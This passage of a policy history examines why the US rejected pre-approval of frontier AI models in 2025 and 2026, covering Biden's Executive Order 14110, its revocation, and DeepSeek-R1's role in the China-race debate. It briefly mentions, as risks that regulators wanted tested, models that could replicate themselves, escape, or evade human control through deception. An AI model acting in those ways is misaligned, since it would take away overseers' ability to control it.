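# The race with China and the US rejection of pre-approval for frontier AI, 2025 to 2026

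## What pre-approval would mean, and who had asked for it before 2025

Under pre-approval, a developer may not release an artificial intelligence (AI) model until a government body authorizes it. This is also called licensing or permissioning. The debate concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. US law has long required such approval for medicines and airliners, but Congress has never required it for AI.

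In 2023 pre-approval had influential supporters in Washington, including senators of both parties and the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. But in 2025 President Donald Trump's second administration dropped the reporting rules that the previous administration had set for the most capable models, renamed the US AI Safety Institute, and made winning a race with China the aim of its AI policy. In 2026, however, it began reviewing models before release and temporarily forced two off the market.

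There are two possible explanations for the US rejection of pre-approval in 2025. The competitiveness argument holds that a rule would make the United States lose its lead over China. The assurance doubt holds that present methods cannot show whether a frontier model is safe, so approval would have no sound basis. An official can hold both views, but they call for different remedies. A faster review would partly address the competitiveness argument but would not resolve the assurance doubt.

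### From voluntary tests to approval

Governments can involve themselves in a model's release to very different degrees. With voluntary testing, a developer lets an outside body examine a model but is free to refuse. In 2024, NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications and information agency, noted that the US AI Safety Institute planned to test leading models this way before and after release. No law required companies to take part.

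A reporting requirement obliges developers to tell the government about a model or its test results, but doesn't let the government stop the release. President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 created one for models above a threshold of computing power. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) suggested a fuller version, in which developers would give regulators their whole argument for a model's safety, and regulators could not penalise or restrict the developers. Officials would get practice in judging such arguments before they had the power to act on them.

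Under required testing, a model must be tested before release, but a bad result does not by itself block the release. NTIA came close to proposing this when it recommended that the government define which models should be tested before their developers publish the weights, the trained parameters that let anyone run the model.

Approval keeps a product off the market by default until the regulator agrees to its sale. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed design for AI approval, describes the disaster after which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) got this power. In 1937 a drug company sold a liquid form of a strep medicine after checking its flavour, appearance and smell but not its toxicity. The liquid contained a chemical used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. A 1938 law made firms submit evidence of safety before selling a drug, but gave the FDA only 60 days to refuse.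 In 1962 Congress extended that to 180 days and also required trials of whether a drug works.

*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) distinguishes a licence to develop a model from a licence to deploy it widely, and gives a practical reason for wanting both, which is that thieves could steal a model, or an employee could leak it, before release. The scheme in *Certified Safe* follows the same reasoning. A company planning a training run above a computing threshold would first need authorisation. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for release and the company would plan an experiment for each one. After training, the company would run the experiments and the regulator would check them. A model that passed would receive a document stating the conditions of its legal use.

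### Safety cases and their substitute

A regulator that can refuse approval needs a basis for granting it. In several older industries that basis is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), a critique of how AI researchers have borrowed the method.

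Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into scope, objectives, arguments and evidence. The scope sets the conditions under which the argument holds, such as who can use the model and behind what safeguards. The objectives define "safe enough". In their illustrative sketch, the risk becomes unacceptable when the yearly chance of causing an event that kills a thousand or more people reaches one in ten million. The arguments have to show that the model meets the objectives, and the evidence (test results, reports from outside experts who attacked the model) has to support the arguments. For the models of 2024, the main argument would have been inability, meaning that the model could not do serious harm even if it tried. Reviewers start by assuming that the system is unsafe, and the developer has to convince them otherwise.

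In nuclear power, petrochemicals and rail, the regulator must accept a safety case before it grants a licence. The alternative is a set of specific rules that the developer follows and the regulator checks. American aircraft certification has thousands of them. *Certified Safe* cites one that requires a flight attendant to have an emergency way into the cockpit in case the pilots are incapacitated. Somebody had to imagine that failure before anyone could write the rule. Aviation has many decades of failures to draw on, while frontier AI has only a few years, and a rule that fits one generation of models may not fit the next. For these reasons, Buhl and colleagues lean towards safety cases for frontier AI. They concede that this approach gives the regulator more discretion and relies on a long technical file that outsiders may never see.

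### The proposals of 2023 and 2024

On May 16, 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses what rules they would enact. According to the rush transcript (Hendrix 2023, *Transcript*), Altman first proposed a new agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the licence. He also proposed audits by independent experts and specific tests that a model must pass before deployment, such as whether it could replicate itself and escape. Small companies, researchers and open-source projects would be exempt. Altman told Senator Mazie Hirono that licensing was needed because of future systems, not because of what models could do in 2023.

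Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the industry, wanted a review like the FDA's, in which a company would have to submit what he called a "safety case". Christina Montgomery of IBM disagreed with both men about creating a new agency and preferred rules for particular uses of AI. Most of the senators seem to have liked the idea of an agency more than IBM did. Pillsbury, a law firm, listed Richard Durbin, Lindsey Graham, Peter Welch and Cory Booker among those who supported a federal AI agency. Hirono was a partial exception because she could not picture a licensing scheme that would cover so vast a technology.

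Graham and Altman both treated Chinese research as a reason to extend the controls abroad, rather than as an objection to them. Hendrix reports that Graham told Altman the senators would never quite get this right without doing something about "the China part of it", and that Altman replied that some set of standards needed global effect. Two years later Altman returned to the Senate for a hearing about beating China, and Fortune (2025) reported that he warned against ill-considered rules that would slow American AI down.

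Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, who led the subcommittee, published a legislative framework in September 2023. AGORA, a database of AI laws and proposals, preserves the text as *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023). The framework would have required developers of models like GPT-4 to register with an independent oversight body. To hold a licence, they would have to maintain programmes for risk management, pre-deployment testing, data governance and incident reporting. This is closer to licensing a company for how it is run than to approving a model, since nothing in the text makes the licence depend on test results. The senators also proposed export controls to keep advanced AI from China and Russia, so they evidently saw no conflict between licensing at home and competing abroad. Inside Privacy reported that Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed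 proposal ready by the end of 2023, but the framework never became law. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) describes a bill that the same two senators proposed two years later.

The executive branch was more cautious. In its 2024 report on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out. It recommended collecting evidence, comparing it with thresholds set in advance, and acting once a model crossed one. The actions it wanted to keep available included licensing before release. It acknowledged that the government lacked the capacity to monitor or respond to many of the risks. Its advice on testing models before releasing their weights was not binding.

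The last of these proposals was also the closest to pre-approval. In April 2024, four senators led by Mitt Romney, a Republican, outlined federal oversight of frontier models in Office of Senator Jack Reed's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*. On December 19, they and Maggie Hassan introduced a bill, U.S. Congress' *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024). It would have covered general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, along with equally large models built for fields such as biology or cyber operations. It would also have created a review office in the Commerce Department, whose head would have had 90 days to review a model's safeguards against chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks, with a presumption of approval, according to Office of Senator Angus King's *King, Colleagues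 Introduce Bipartisan "Preserving American Dominance in AI Act"* (2024). Congress had taken much the same approach to drugs in 1938, whereas a safety case starts from the presumption that the system is unsafe.

That Congress ended two weeks later, and AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) lists the bill as defunct. (California's legislature passed a frontier-model bill that year, SB 1047, but it required safety plans rather than approval, and the governor vetoed it.) The administration that took office in January 2025 therefore inherited a reporting duty, a testing institute and some unfinished proposals, but no licensing regime to abolish.

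### Four versions of the competitiveness argument

The claim that pre-approval would hand the race to China can mean any of four things, and evidence for one often doesn't support another.

The simplest objection to pre-approval is that it takes time. The median FDA review of a new drug took 11 months in 2022, down from 32.5 in 1980, and *Certified Safe* observes that no lead in frontier AI lasts longer than a year. A drug-style review could therefore use up the whole lead. The comparison probably overstates the delay, since most tests on a model run far faster than a clinical trial and the regulator would have few applicants at once. Still, anyone making this objection needs to estimate both the delay and the lead.

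Another objection is that compliance costs money, which large firms can afford more easily, so pre-approval may deter new entrants. Altman's exemption for small companies and the Romney bill's stated aim of not barring new entrants both address this concern. *Certified Safe* rates it as one of the easier problems, because a high computing threshold catches only the richest developers and the government could subsidise the rest. The objection is also mainly about competition among American firms. To apply it to the race with China, its proponents would have to show that the deterred entrants would have widened the US lead.

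Another objection is that rules bind Americans while Chinese models spread anyway. The Romney bill partly addressed this on paper, since it covered any large enough model "accessible to users in the United States", wherever the developer was based, but enforcement would be harder. NTIA warned that once a capability appears in an open-weight model, it may be impossible to remove it from circulation, and restrictions on weights depend largely on other countries adopting similar ones. It seems to me that a quicker or cheaper review would do less to answer this objection than the others.

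The last version of the claim is that whoever leads in AI gains military power and sets the world's standards. *Certified Safe* accepts the military half and treats a lost lead as a threat to US national security. At the 2023 hearing, Senator Christopher Coons raised the other half, the worry that Chinese systems would carry the values of the Chinese Communist Party. This claim makes losing the lead more serious, but it isn't an argument against approval unless someone shows that approval would cause the loss. It can even support review, because such a valuable model is a target for theft, and the scheme in *Certified Safe* includes security checks that begin before training.

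### The assurance doubt

Some credible supporters of more oversight also doubt that developers can reliably assure safety. Buhl and colleagues write that for systems with much more dangerous capabilities "we do not yet know how to reliably assure the safety". A developer can no longer argue that a model is safe because it is unable to do the harm once the model has that ability. The developer must then show that the safeguards hold or that the model will not use the ability.

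*Certified Safe* argues that the problem starts earlier, when the list of requirements is written. Regulators may fail to foresee a harm, or may assume that future harms will resemble past ones. Even a model that meets every requirement may fail through a combination of faults that none of them covers. Feakins and colleagues object that AI developers usually call a model safe to deploy because they looked for problems at the end and found none. An aircraft engine is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and the test flights only add to that. They propose a safety case that begins with the design and continues until the system is retired, so they are criticising current practice, not the idea of assurance.

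Doubt that anyone can show a model is safe does not lead directly to rejecting pre-approval, since a regulator who puts the burden of proof on the developer would respond by withholding the licence. The doubt supports release without approval only if withholding the licence would do too much harm, and the harm people in Washington most often had in mind was losing the lead over China. The doubt and the race with China can therefore be parts of a single argument, which makes it hard to say how much each contributed to the rejection.

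### Four checks on the decisions

Four checks help to tell the explanations apart in a particular decision.

- **Whether the decision came before the argument.** A Chinese advance cannot have caused an order that the president signed a week earlier, though it may explain why officials later stood by the order.
- **What reasons officials stated.** Orders and speeches are the most direct evidence and also the easiest to shape for an audience. Silence about testing methods counts for something in a long document that mentions China often.
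- **What they kept and what they cut.** An official worried about delay would cut whatever holds up a release and could happily keep voluntary tests. An official who doubted the tests would have reason to fund better ones, or else to stop relying on them at all.
- **Whether approval later returned while the race went on.** If the government took control of releases with China still close behind, fear of China cannot have been enough to rule approval out. The same holds for the assurance doubt if the methods of testing had not much improved in the meantime.

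A decision can also fit neither explanation. Officials may dislike regulation in general, doubt that they have the legal power, or suspect that companies asking for licences want to shut out rivals.

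## The revocation of Executive Order 14110, January 2025

Biden created the reporting duty through Executive Order 14110, which he signed on October 30, 2023. Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, the first day of his new term, and issued a replacement, Executive Order 14179, three days later. Biden's order had never given anyone the power to refuse a release, so revoking it did not change what permission developers needed.

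### What section 4.2 required

The duty was in section 4.2 and applied to "dual-use foundation models". *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (AGORA, 2023) defines these as general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its examples are helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model meets the definition even if its developer adds safeguards.

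Biden gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring information from companies that were developing such models or intended to. They had to describe their training plans, disclose who held the model's weights, and explain how they protected the training and the weights. They also had to report the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws, and describe what they had done in response. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department, was to write guidance for these tests. Until it did, companies had to report any tests they had run on whether a model could replicate itself, influence real or virtual events, find and exploit software vulnerabilities, or help people obtain biological weapons. Section 4.2 did not require them to run such tests.

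Until Commerce set its own thresholds, the duty covered any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Anyone with a computing cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second also had to report its location and computing power. Running at its theoretical maximum, such a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in under twelve days.

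In one part of section 4.2, Biden told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report any foreign customer who used their machines to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks.

Biden required the reports from American developers under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president demand information from companies to prepare industry for the national defence. Section 4.2 obliged a company to report its red-teaming results, but even if the results were bad, it could release the model the next day.

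The order came closest to pre-approval in section 4.4, where Biden asked the Secretary of Homeland Security for recommendations on regulating or overseeing models that might help someone make weapons of mass destruction. The recommendations could include mandatory safety evaluations, but the president would have needed to find the legal authority to act on them.

### The quarterly reporting rule

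Commerce gave the job to its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also runs export controls. BIS began with a single mandatory survey on January 26, 2024. Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers* noted that major developers and providers of computing power had already answered it by the time BIS proposed a permanent system that September.

Under the proposed rule, published in the Federal Register (2024), a company would email BIS every quarter if it was carrying out a training run above 10^26 operations or planned one within six months. The same would apply to large computing clusters. BIS would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them and seven days to answer any follow-ups. The questions would have to cover the topics in section 4.2 but could go beyond them. A company that stopped doing anything reportable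 would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop emailing BIS.

BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies were above the thresholds, and that the threshold for models exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". It expected the reports to take 5,000 hours a year across all the companies. Split equally among 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly two months of one employee's time.

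BIS also defended the rule partly on grounds of competitiveness, though the same concern could be used to argue against a reporting duty. It said that other countries were building these models into their militaries, so American defence firms would have to do the same to keep up. The government therefore needed to know which models existed and whether they were reliable, and the information might show that it should stimulate development. When it announced the rule, BIS described the information as imperative for "furthering America's technological leadership".

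Bullock (2024), in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, read the public comments and found that no leading developer objected to mandatory reporting in principle. Anthropic asked to report twice a year instead of four times and to have more time to answer. OpenAI wanted BIS to collect only standardised information relevant to national security. Bullock concluded that reporting would probably last unless the next administration scrapped the rule.

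BIS had not issued a final version when Trump took office, and the revocation removed the order that had called for one. *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (Export Compliance Daily, September 2025) still listed the rule among those at the final stage in the bureau's spring agenda. Entries can stay on such agendas long after work on them has stopped, so this is weak evidence that anyone in the Trump administration meant to finish the rule.

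### The pledge and the platform

Trump promised the repeal at a rally in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, on December 2, 2023, about a month after Biden signed the order. Barton (2023) covered the rally in *Trump jump-starts Iowa caucus turnout effort, blasts Biden in Cedar Rapids*. Trump's stated reason was censorship. According to the Washington Examiner's *Trump vows to cancel Biden executive order on AI*, he accused Alejandro Mayorkas, the Secretary of Homeland Security, of using AI to censor political speech, and promised both to cancel the order and to ban such censorship "on day one".

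The Republican Party (2024) added two more reasons in the platform it adopted in July, calling the order dangerous because it hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas on the development of this technology". Republicans would instead support AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing". The paragraph on AI doesn't mention China. The party addressed China in the chapter on trade, where it promised to phase out imports of essential Chinese goods and stop Chinese purchases of American property and industries.

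The complaint about left-wing ideas makes little sense for section 4.2, which dealt with weapons, cyberattacks and the theft of weights, but it fits other parts of the order better. One of Biden's eight guiding principles was that AI policy must be consistent with "advancing equity and civil rights", and Defense One (2024) reported that an early result of the order was a final rule against discrimination by AI systems in health programmes. The reporting duty may well have been revoked because it was in the same document as these provisions.

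Trump's supporters in the technology industry brought China into the debate over the order. Fortune reported in July 2024 that the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had criticised the order's computing threshold. On a podcast explaining his support for Trump, Andreessen worried that America would hold itself back with onerous regulations "while China lights up on this". His business partner, Ben Horowitz, read out the platform's promise of repeal, approved of it, and said the two of them had discussed the proposals with Trump over dinner. This version of the competitiveness argument evidently reached Trump, but he had pledged repeal seven months earlier for a different reason.

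Trump did talk about competing with China that summer, but in connection with AI's need for electricity. The Washington Post's *Trump Allies Draft AI Order to Launch ‘Manhattan Projects’ for Defense* (2024) describes a podcast on which he relayed what Silicon Valley "geniuses" had said about the energy AI would need to compete with China. The same article reports that Trump's allies were drafting a replacement order. They wanted military AI projects, an immediate review of burdensome regulations, and "industry-led" agencies to evaluate models and secure systems from foreign adversaries. Staff of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank run by former Trump officials, had reportedly worked on the draft, though the institute denied that it was an official position. Whoever wrote the draft seems to have thought models were worth evaluating, and objected mainly to the government being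 in charge. This is some evidence against the assurance doubt as a motive, at least among these allies.

### The orders of January 20 and January 23

Trump revoked Biden's order in Executive Order 14148, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (White House, 2025). Biden's order was one of 78 orders and memoranda that Trump rescinded at once, according to the White House's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*. It is listed between an order on Covid vaccination for federal workers and one on sanctions in the West Bank. The opening section justifies the whole list by citing diversity programmes, open borders and "climate extremism", and gives no reasons related to AI or China.

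Trump had promised the revocation more than thirteen months earlier, so the Chinese company DeepSeek's release of its R1 model on the day of the revocation cannot have been the cause.

Three days later, Trump gave reasons specific to AI in Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). He made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" for the sake of human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security, and called for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". He asked advisers for an action plan within 180 days and told them to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order for anything that might obstruct the new policy. Agencies were then to suspend, revise or rescind those measures as far as the law allowed, and to grant every available exemption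 in the meantime.

In the accompanying fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America's AI Leadership* (2025), the White House more bluntly accused Biden of imposing "onerous and unnecessary government control over the development of AI" with requirements that would stifle innovation and "threaten American technological leadership". It also mistakenly credited the new order with revoking Biden's. Trump had already done so in an order on January 20, and his letter to the Speaker of the House that March attributes the revocation to that order.

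Free speech was the most durable of the stated reasons, appearing in Cedar Rapids, in the platform, and at the end of the fact sheet. The complaint about left-wing ideas became a complaint about ideological bias. The platform added innovation, and dominance became the official aim only in January. Neither Executive Order 14179 nor its fact sheet mentions China, though dominance implies a rival and someone in the White House very likely had China in mind. But the officials did not try to estimate how far ahead America was or how much quarterly reporting by email would reduce that lead.

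Neither document suggests that red-teaming gives unreliable results or that the government would be unable to interpret them. Both are short, so the omission proves little, but they contain even less support for these doubts about testing than for the competitiveness argument.

### What ended and what survived

The revocation immediately ended Biden's instruction to collect the reports, the interim thresholds that depended on it, and the instruction to propose that cloud companies report on foreign customers. An official worried mainly about China would have had good reason to keep the cloud provision, because it could have shown which Chinese firms were training large models on American machines. Trump could have kept it by revoking only parts of the order, as presidents sometimes do, but he revoked the entire order.

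Much of the legal authority behind the order survived. The Defense Production Act is a statute, and the 2012 order under which Commerce uses the Act's powers was not among the 78 that Trump rescinded. The proposal on cloud companies had relied on a national emergency over cyberattacks, declared in 2015, and Trump told Congress in the March letter that this emergency remained in effect. The government could therefore still demand most of the same information.

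The measures that agencies had already taken under the order outlasted it. Trump gave the White House budget office 60 days to revise two memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI. The AI Safety Institute kept working under its old name until June. Another of Biden's AI orders, signed on January 14, 2025 to speed the building of infrastructure, remained in force until July 23, according to the notes in CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*. It may have lasted longer because it dealt with American economic competitiveness in AI.

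### What the order had cost and achieved

Critics' first complaint was about law and process. Prominent Republicans objected that Biden was using emergency powers in peacetime, and the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a libertarian group, repeated the point in its comment on the BIS rule. Bullock notes that President George H.W. Bush warned in 1992 that collecting industrial data under the same section of the Act in peacetime would "intrude inappropriately into the lives of Americans". Bullock nonetheless thought the objection legally weak, because Congress had written the section broadly and presidents of both parties had used the Act for purposes far from arms production. Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, complained in its *Trump pledges to ax Biden’s AI executive order* that the order had politicised AI and derailed bipartisan work on legislation. If that is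 right, the order may have made a licensing law less likely.

Critics also complained that the order hurt innovation. Some investors and start-ups told The Washington Post that it burdened them, and critics quoted by the Washington Examiner warned that it put American dominance over rivals like China at risk. At a Senate hearing in July 2024, J.D. Vance, a senator who was soon to become Trump's running mate, worried that overregulation would entrench the big technology companies. These claims are hard to reconcile with section 4.2, which applied to only a handful of rich companies, if any, and held up no releases. A start-up would have had to report to BIS only after raising enough money for one of the largest training runs in history.

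The critics had a better case about where the reporting might lead. BIS could change the thresholds and ask for any information it chose, and a company that failed to answer risked civil and criminal penalties. The rule's defenders agreed that it was a beginning. Bullock called it an important first step in regulating frontier models, because most of the more ambitious schemes would need the government to collect and understand safety information, and officials would learn how by doing it. Voluntary promises were a poor substitute because companies could choose what to share and when.

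By January 2025, the order had achieved modest results on frontier models. The government had an unfinished rule and the answers to one survey, which it kept confidential. Aaron Cooper of BSA, a software industry group, told Fortune during the campaign that there was "a lot of similarity" between the Trump and Biden administrations' approaches to AI policy.

### Whether repealing a reporting duty closes off approval

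The revocation of Executive Order 14110 did not remove any legal power to refuse the release of a frontier AI model, because no such power existed. It also created no new legal obstacle to Congress or a later president establishing one.

The revocation did remove a source of information that an approval system would have needed. A licensing body has to know which models are coming, what tests their developers have run and what the results mean. The quarterly reports would have covered the models and tests, and given BIS staff some practice at interpreting the results. Buhl and colleagues favoured early reporting for much the same reason. Without the reports, a government that later wanted to require approval would start with less information and experience, and would rely more on what companies chose to tell it.

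The repeal is also evidence of officials' attitude to regulation. Those who described a duty to report as "government control over AI development and deployment" were very unlikely to propose licences that winter. But the repeal is weak evidence that fear of China caused that attitude. The reporting duty caused negligible delay and cost the companies little, so there was little basis for arguing that it made them less competitive. The first reasons Trump and the party gave were censorship and left-wing ideas, and a general dislike of regulation explains most of the rest.

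The repeal was also easy to undo. The Defense Production Act was still in force, so any president, including Trump, could order Commerce to collect the reports again.

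## DeepSeek-R1 as an argument against US regulation

On January 20, 2025, the day Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, a model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 at mathematics and programming. A week later, the share prices of American technology companies fell sharply, and Trump's adviser on AI cited the model as evidence that the revocation had been right. A year later, the adviser was still warning that regulation could make the US lose the race, but by then he meant state laws.

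### The model and the market

R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI had previewed its own reasoning model, o1, four months earlier. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares the two. R1 solved 79.8% of the problems in a high school mathematics competition, against 79.2% for o1, and both did better than about 96% of human competitors in programming contests. o1 was ahead on graduate-level science questions, by 75.7% to 71.5%, and far ahead at recalling facts, by 47% to 30.1%. DeepSeek took the o1 scores from OpenAI's reports because its researchers had trouble accessing o1 from mainland China. But by January 24, R1 shared first place with o1 and a Google model in a style-adjusted ranking on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers without knowing which model wrote them.

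DeepSeek put R1's weights online under the MIT License, which lets anyone use, change and resell them, while OpenAI kept o1's weights secret and sold access to the model. DeepSeek also sold access to R1. S&P Global reported prices of $0.55 per million input tokens (fragments of words) and $2.19 per million output tokens, well below what OpenAI charged for o1.

On Monday, January 27, Nvidia, the American company whose chips most AI developers use, lost 17% of its market value. StratNews Global's *Nvidia Sees Historic $593 Billion Drop Amid DeepSeek Disruption* calls this the largest one-day loss by any company on Wall Street, more than double the previous record. *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek* (Meyer, 2025) put the fall across all US stocks at over $1 trillion. If a good model needed so few chips, American companies might have been planning to buy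 more than they needed.

The size of the fall baffled Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, an American competitor of OpenAI and DeepSeek. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, he argued that the real advance was V3, the general model that DeepSeek had released in December and then used as the base for R1. He suspected that R1 drew more attention partly because it showed users its reasoning, which o1 hid. CSIS, a Washington think tank, noted in *DeepSeek's Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race* that three other Chinese labs announced models at about the same time and claimed that these matched o1.

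### How DeepSeek built R1

Guo and colleagues first trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, on problems whose answers a computer program could check. R1-Zero made 16 attempts at each problem, and an attempt earned a reward mainly for reaching the right answer. The training program then adjusted the model to make attempts with rewards above the average for the 16 more likely and those below it less likely. Nobody graded the reasoning or gave the model examples to imitate. R1-Zero's score on the mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

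R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. For R1, the researchers added examples of readable reasoning and rounds of training, including some meant to make the model more helpful and less harmful. They published the method along with the weights.

According to press reports in January, researchers at OpenAI believed DeepSeek had trained R1 on the outputs of OpenAI's models. If Chinese developers could keep up only by copying American models, a rule that delayed an American release would also delay the Chinese copy, so the United States would lose less of its lead.

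When the R1 paper went through peer review at the journal Nature, DeepSeek told the referees that the model had not learned by copying OpenAI's reasoning examples, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. Guo and colleagues concede that the web pages used to train V3 contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but say they did not add these on purpose. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, found the denial as convincing as anything one could expect in a publication. Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at the AI company Hugging Face who reviewed the paper, could not be certain, but said other labs' attempts to replicate R1 suggested that the method worked well enough without copying.

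DeepSeek has not published its training data, so outsiders can't settle the question. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, a critique by an AI governance researcher, calls for mandatory data documentation and independent audits for similar reasons. On current evidence, copying was probably not essential to R1's reasoning ability, and delaying American releases would not have stopped DeepSeek from developing it.

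### What the cost figures cover

DeepSeek's reported training cost of less than $6 million is for V3, though many people in January 2025 believed it was for R1, and Meyer reported it that way. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 2.788 million hours on Nvidia's H800 chips, at an assumed rent of $2 an hour, for a total of $5.576 million. This covers the final training of V3 but, as S&P Global pointed out, leaves out salaries, research and earlier experiments.

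DeepSeek disclosed the cost of turning V3 into R1 in the version of the paper that Nature published in September 2025. Guo and colleagues count 101,000 chip hours for R1-Zero, 5,000 for preparing training examples and 41,000 for R1, which comes to $294,000 at the same $2 an hour. That figure excludes their earlier trials of the method on a smaller model with different chips. Adding the cost of V3 brings the total to about $5.9 million.

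Some people suspected that DeepSeek was hiding a much larger training bill. Epoch AI, a research group, found this implausible. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) reaches a similar result using general formulas, which predict that a model of V3's design should need about 2.5 million chip hours, close to the 2.8 million that DeepSeek reported.

But a training run is a small part of what an AI company spends, so people who compared the $6 million with the billions that American companies were investing were comparing one training run with whole companies' budgets. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, estimated that DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion, plus $944 million to operate. That isn't the cost of R1 either, because DeepSeek shared the servers with High-Flyer, a related investment firm that also used them for trading.

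Other training runs are a fairer comparison, and DeepSeek was efficient by that standard. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) notes that Meta's Llama 3.1 took 30.84 million GPU hours on better chips, about eleven times as many as V3, for similar or worse performance. Amodei wrote that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. He estimated that the cost of reaching a given level of performance fell about fourfold each year, and that V3 roughly fit this trend. Amodei had an interest in playing down a competitor, but he conceded that it was new and geopolitically significant for a Chinese company to be the first to show the expected fall in cost.

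### How R1 entered the debate

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who had warned in 2024 that regulation would let China pull ahead, called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment" (Hetzner, *Marc Andreessen warns Chinese ChatGPT rival DeepSeek is ‘AI’s Sputnik moment’*, January 27, 2025). Sputnik was the satellite with which the Soviet Union beat America into space in 1957. The comparison does not obviously favour deregulation, because the federal government responded to Sputnik with an expensive crash programme, as Rampell (2025) recalls in *Why DeepSeek Is a Gift to the American People*, an essay on the website of Andreessen's firm.

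Trump (2025) discussed DeepSeek the same day in *Remarks at a House Republican Conference Dinner in Miami, Florida*. He began with the revocation of Biden's order, which he said would let AI companies "focus on being the best, not just being the most woken". He then said he had been reading about DeepSeek "over the last couple of days". If the reports of a cheaper method were true, he said, they were good news because American companies could spend less too. He also called the release a wake-up call for American industry to compete harder. He promised to "unleash our tech companies" but did not say that Biden's order had helped DeepSeek catch up.

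David Sacks, the venture capitalist who advised Trump on AI and cryptocurrency, connected DeepSeek-R1 to Biden's executive order on AI. Fox Business' *Trump crypto czar praises ending of Biden-era executive order* quotes his post that Trump was right to rescind the order because it had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". He added that China obviously would not. Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, went further and blamed DeepSeek's progress on Biden's AI policies, according to Bloomberg Government's *China's DeepSeek AI Model Triggers Urgency, Skepticism on Hill* (January 29, 2025).

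Cruz already held this view when R1 came out. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI* summarises a speech he gave before he became chairman, and so before R1, in which he warned that regulation would put America behind China. DeepSeek gave him and Andreessen a vivid example of a danger they already believed in.

On February 11, Vice President J.D. Vance told a summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill AI just as it was taking off. *Vance stakes claim to US leadership in AI* (Garver, 2025) quotes him as saying that the United States "is the leader in AI" and that the administration planned to keep it that way.

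In April, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute told a House hearing about DeepSeek that China had caught up. The essays attached to his testimony, *Submitted Statement of Adam Thierer* (2025), include R Street's *Ramifications of China's DeepSeek Moment, Part 3*, which urges the left to give up the "fear-based rhetoric" of the Biden years. At a Senate hearing in May, Cruz attacked Biden's order for laying the groundwork for audits, risk assessments and regulatory certifications, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Later, in the Senate Commerce Committee's *We Must Do Both*, he contrasted America's light-touch approach to the early internet with what he called Europe's heavy-handed system of prior approval, and said that America cannot lose the AI race to China.

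By January 2026 there was no longer a federal reporting duty to criticize, but Sacks told Marc Benioff, chief executive of the software company Salesforce, that 1,200 different state AI laws could make America lose the race (Fortune, 2026).

### Whether the argument holds

The case against regulation that Sacks and Cruz drew from R1 has three premises: that China is close behind the United States, that American rules slow American companies, and that time lost in the race is impossible, or at least very hard, to regain. If all three are true, a rule that delays releases could cause the United States to lose its lead permanently.

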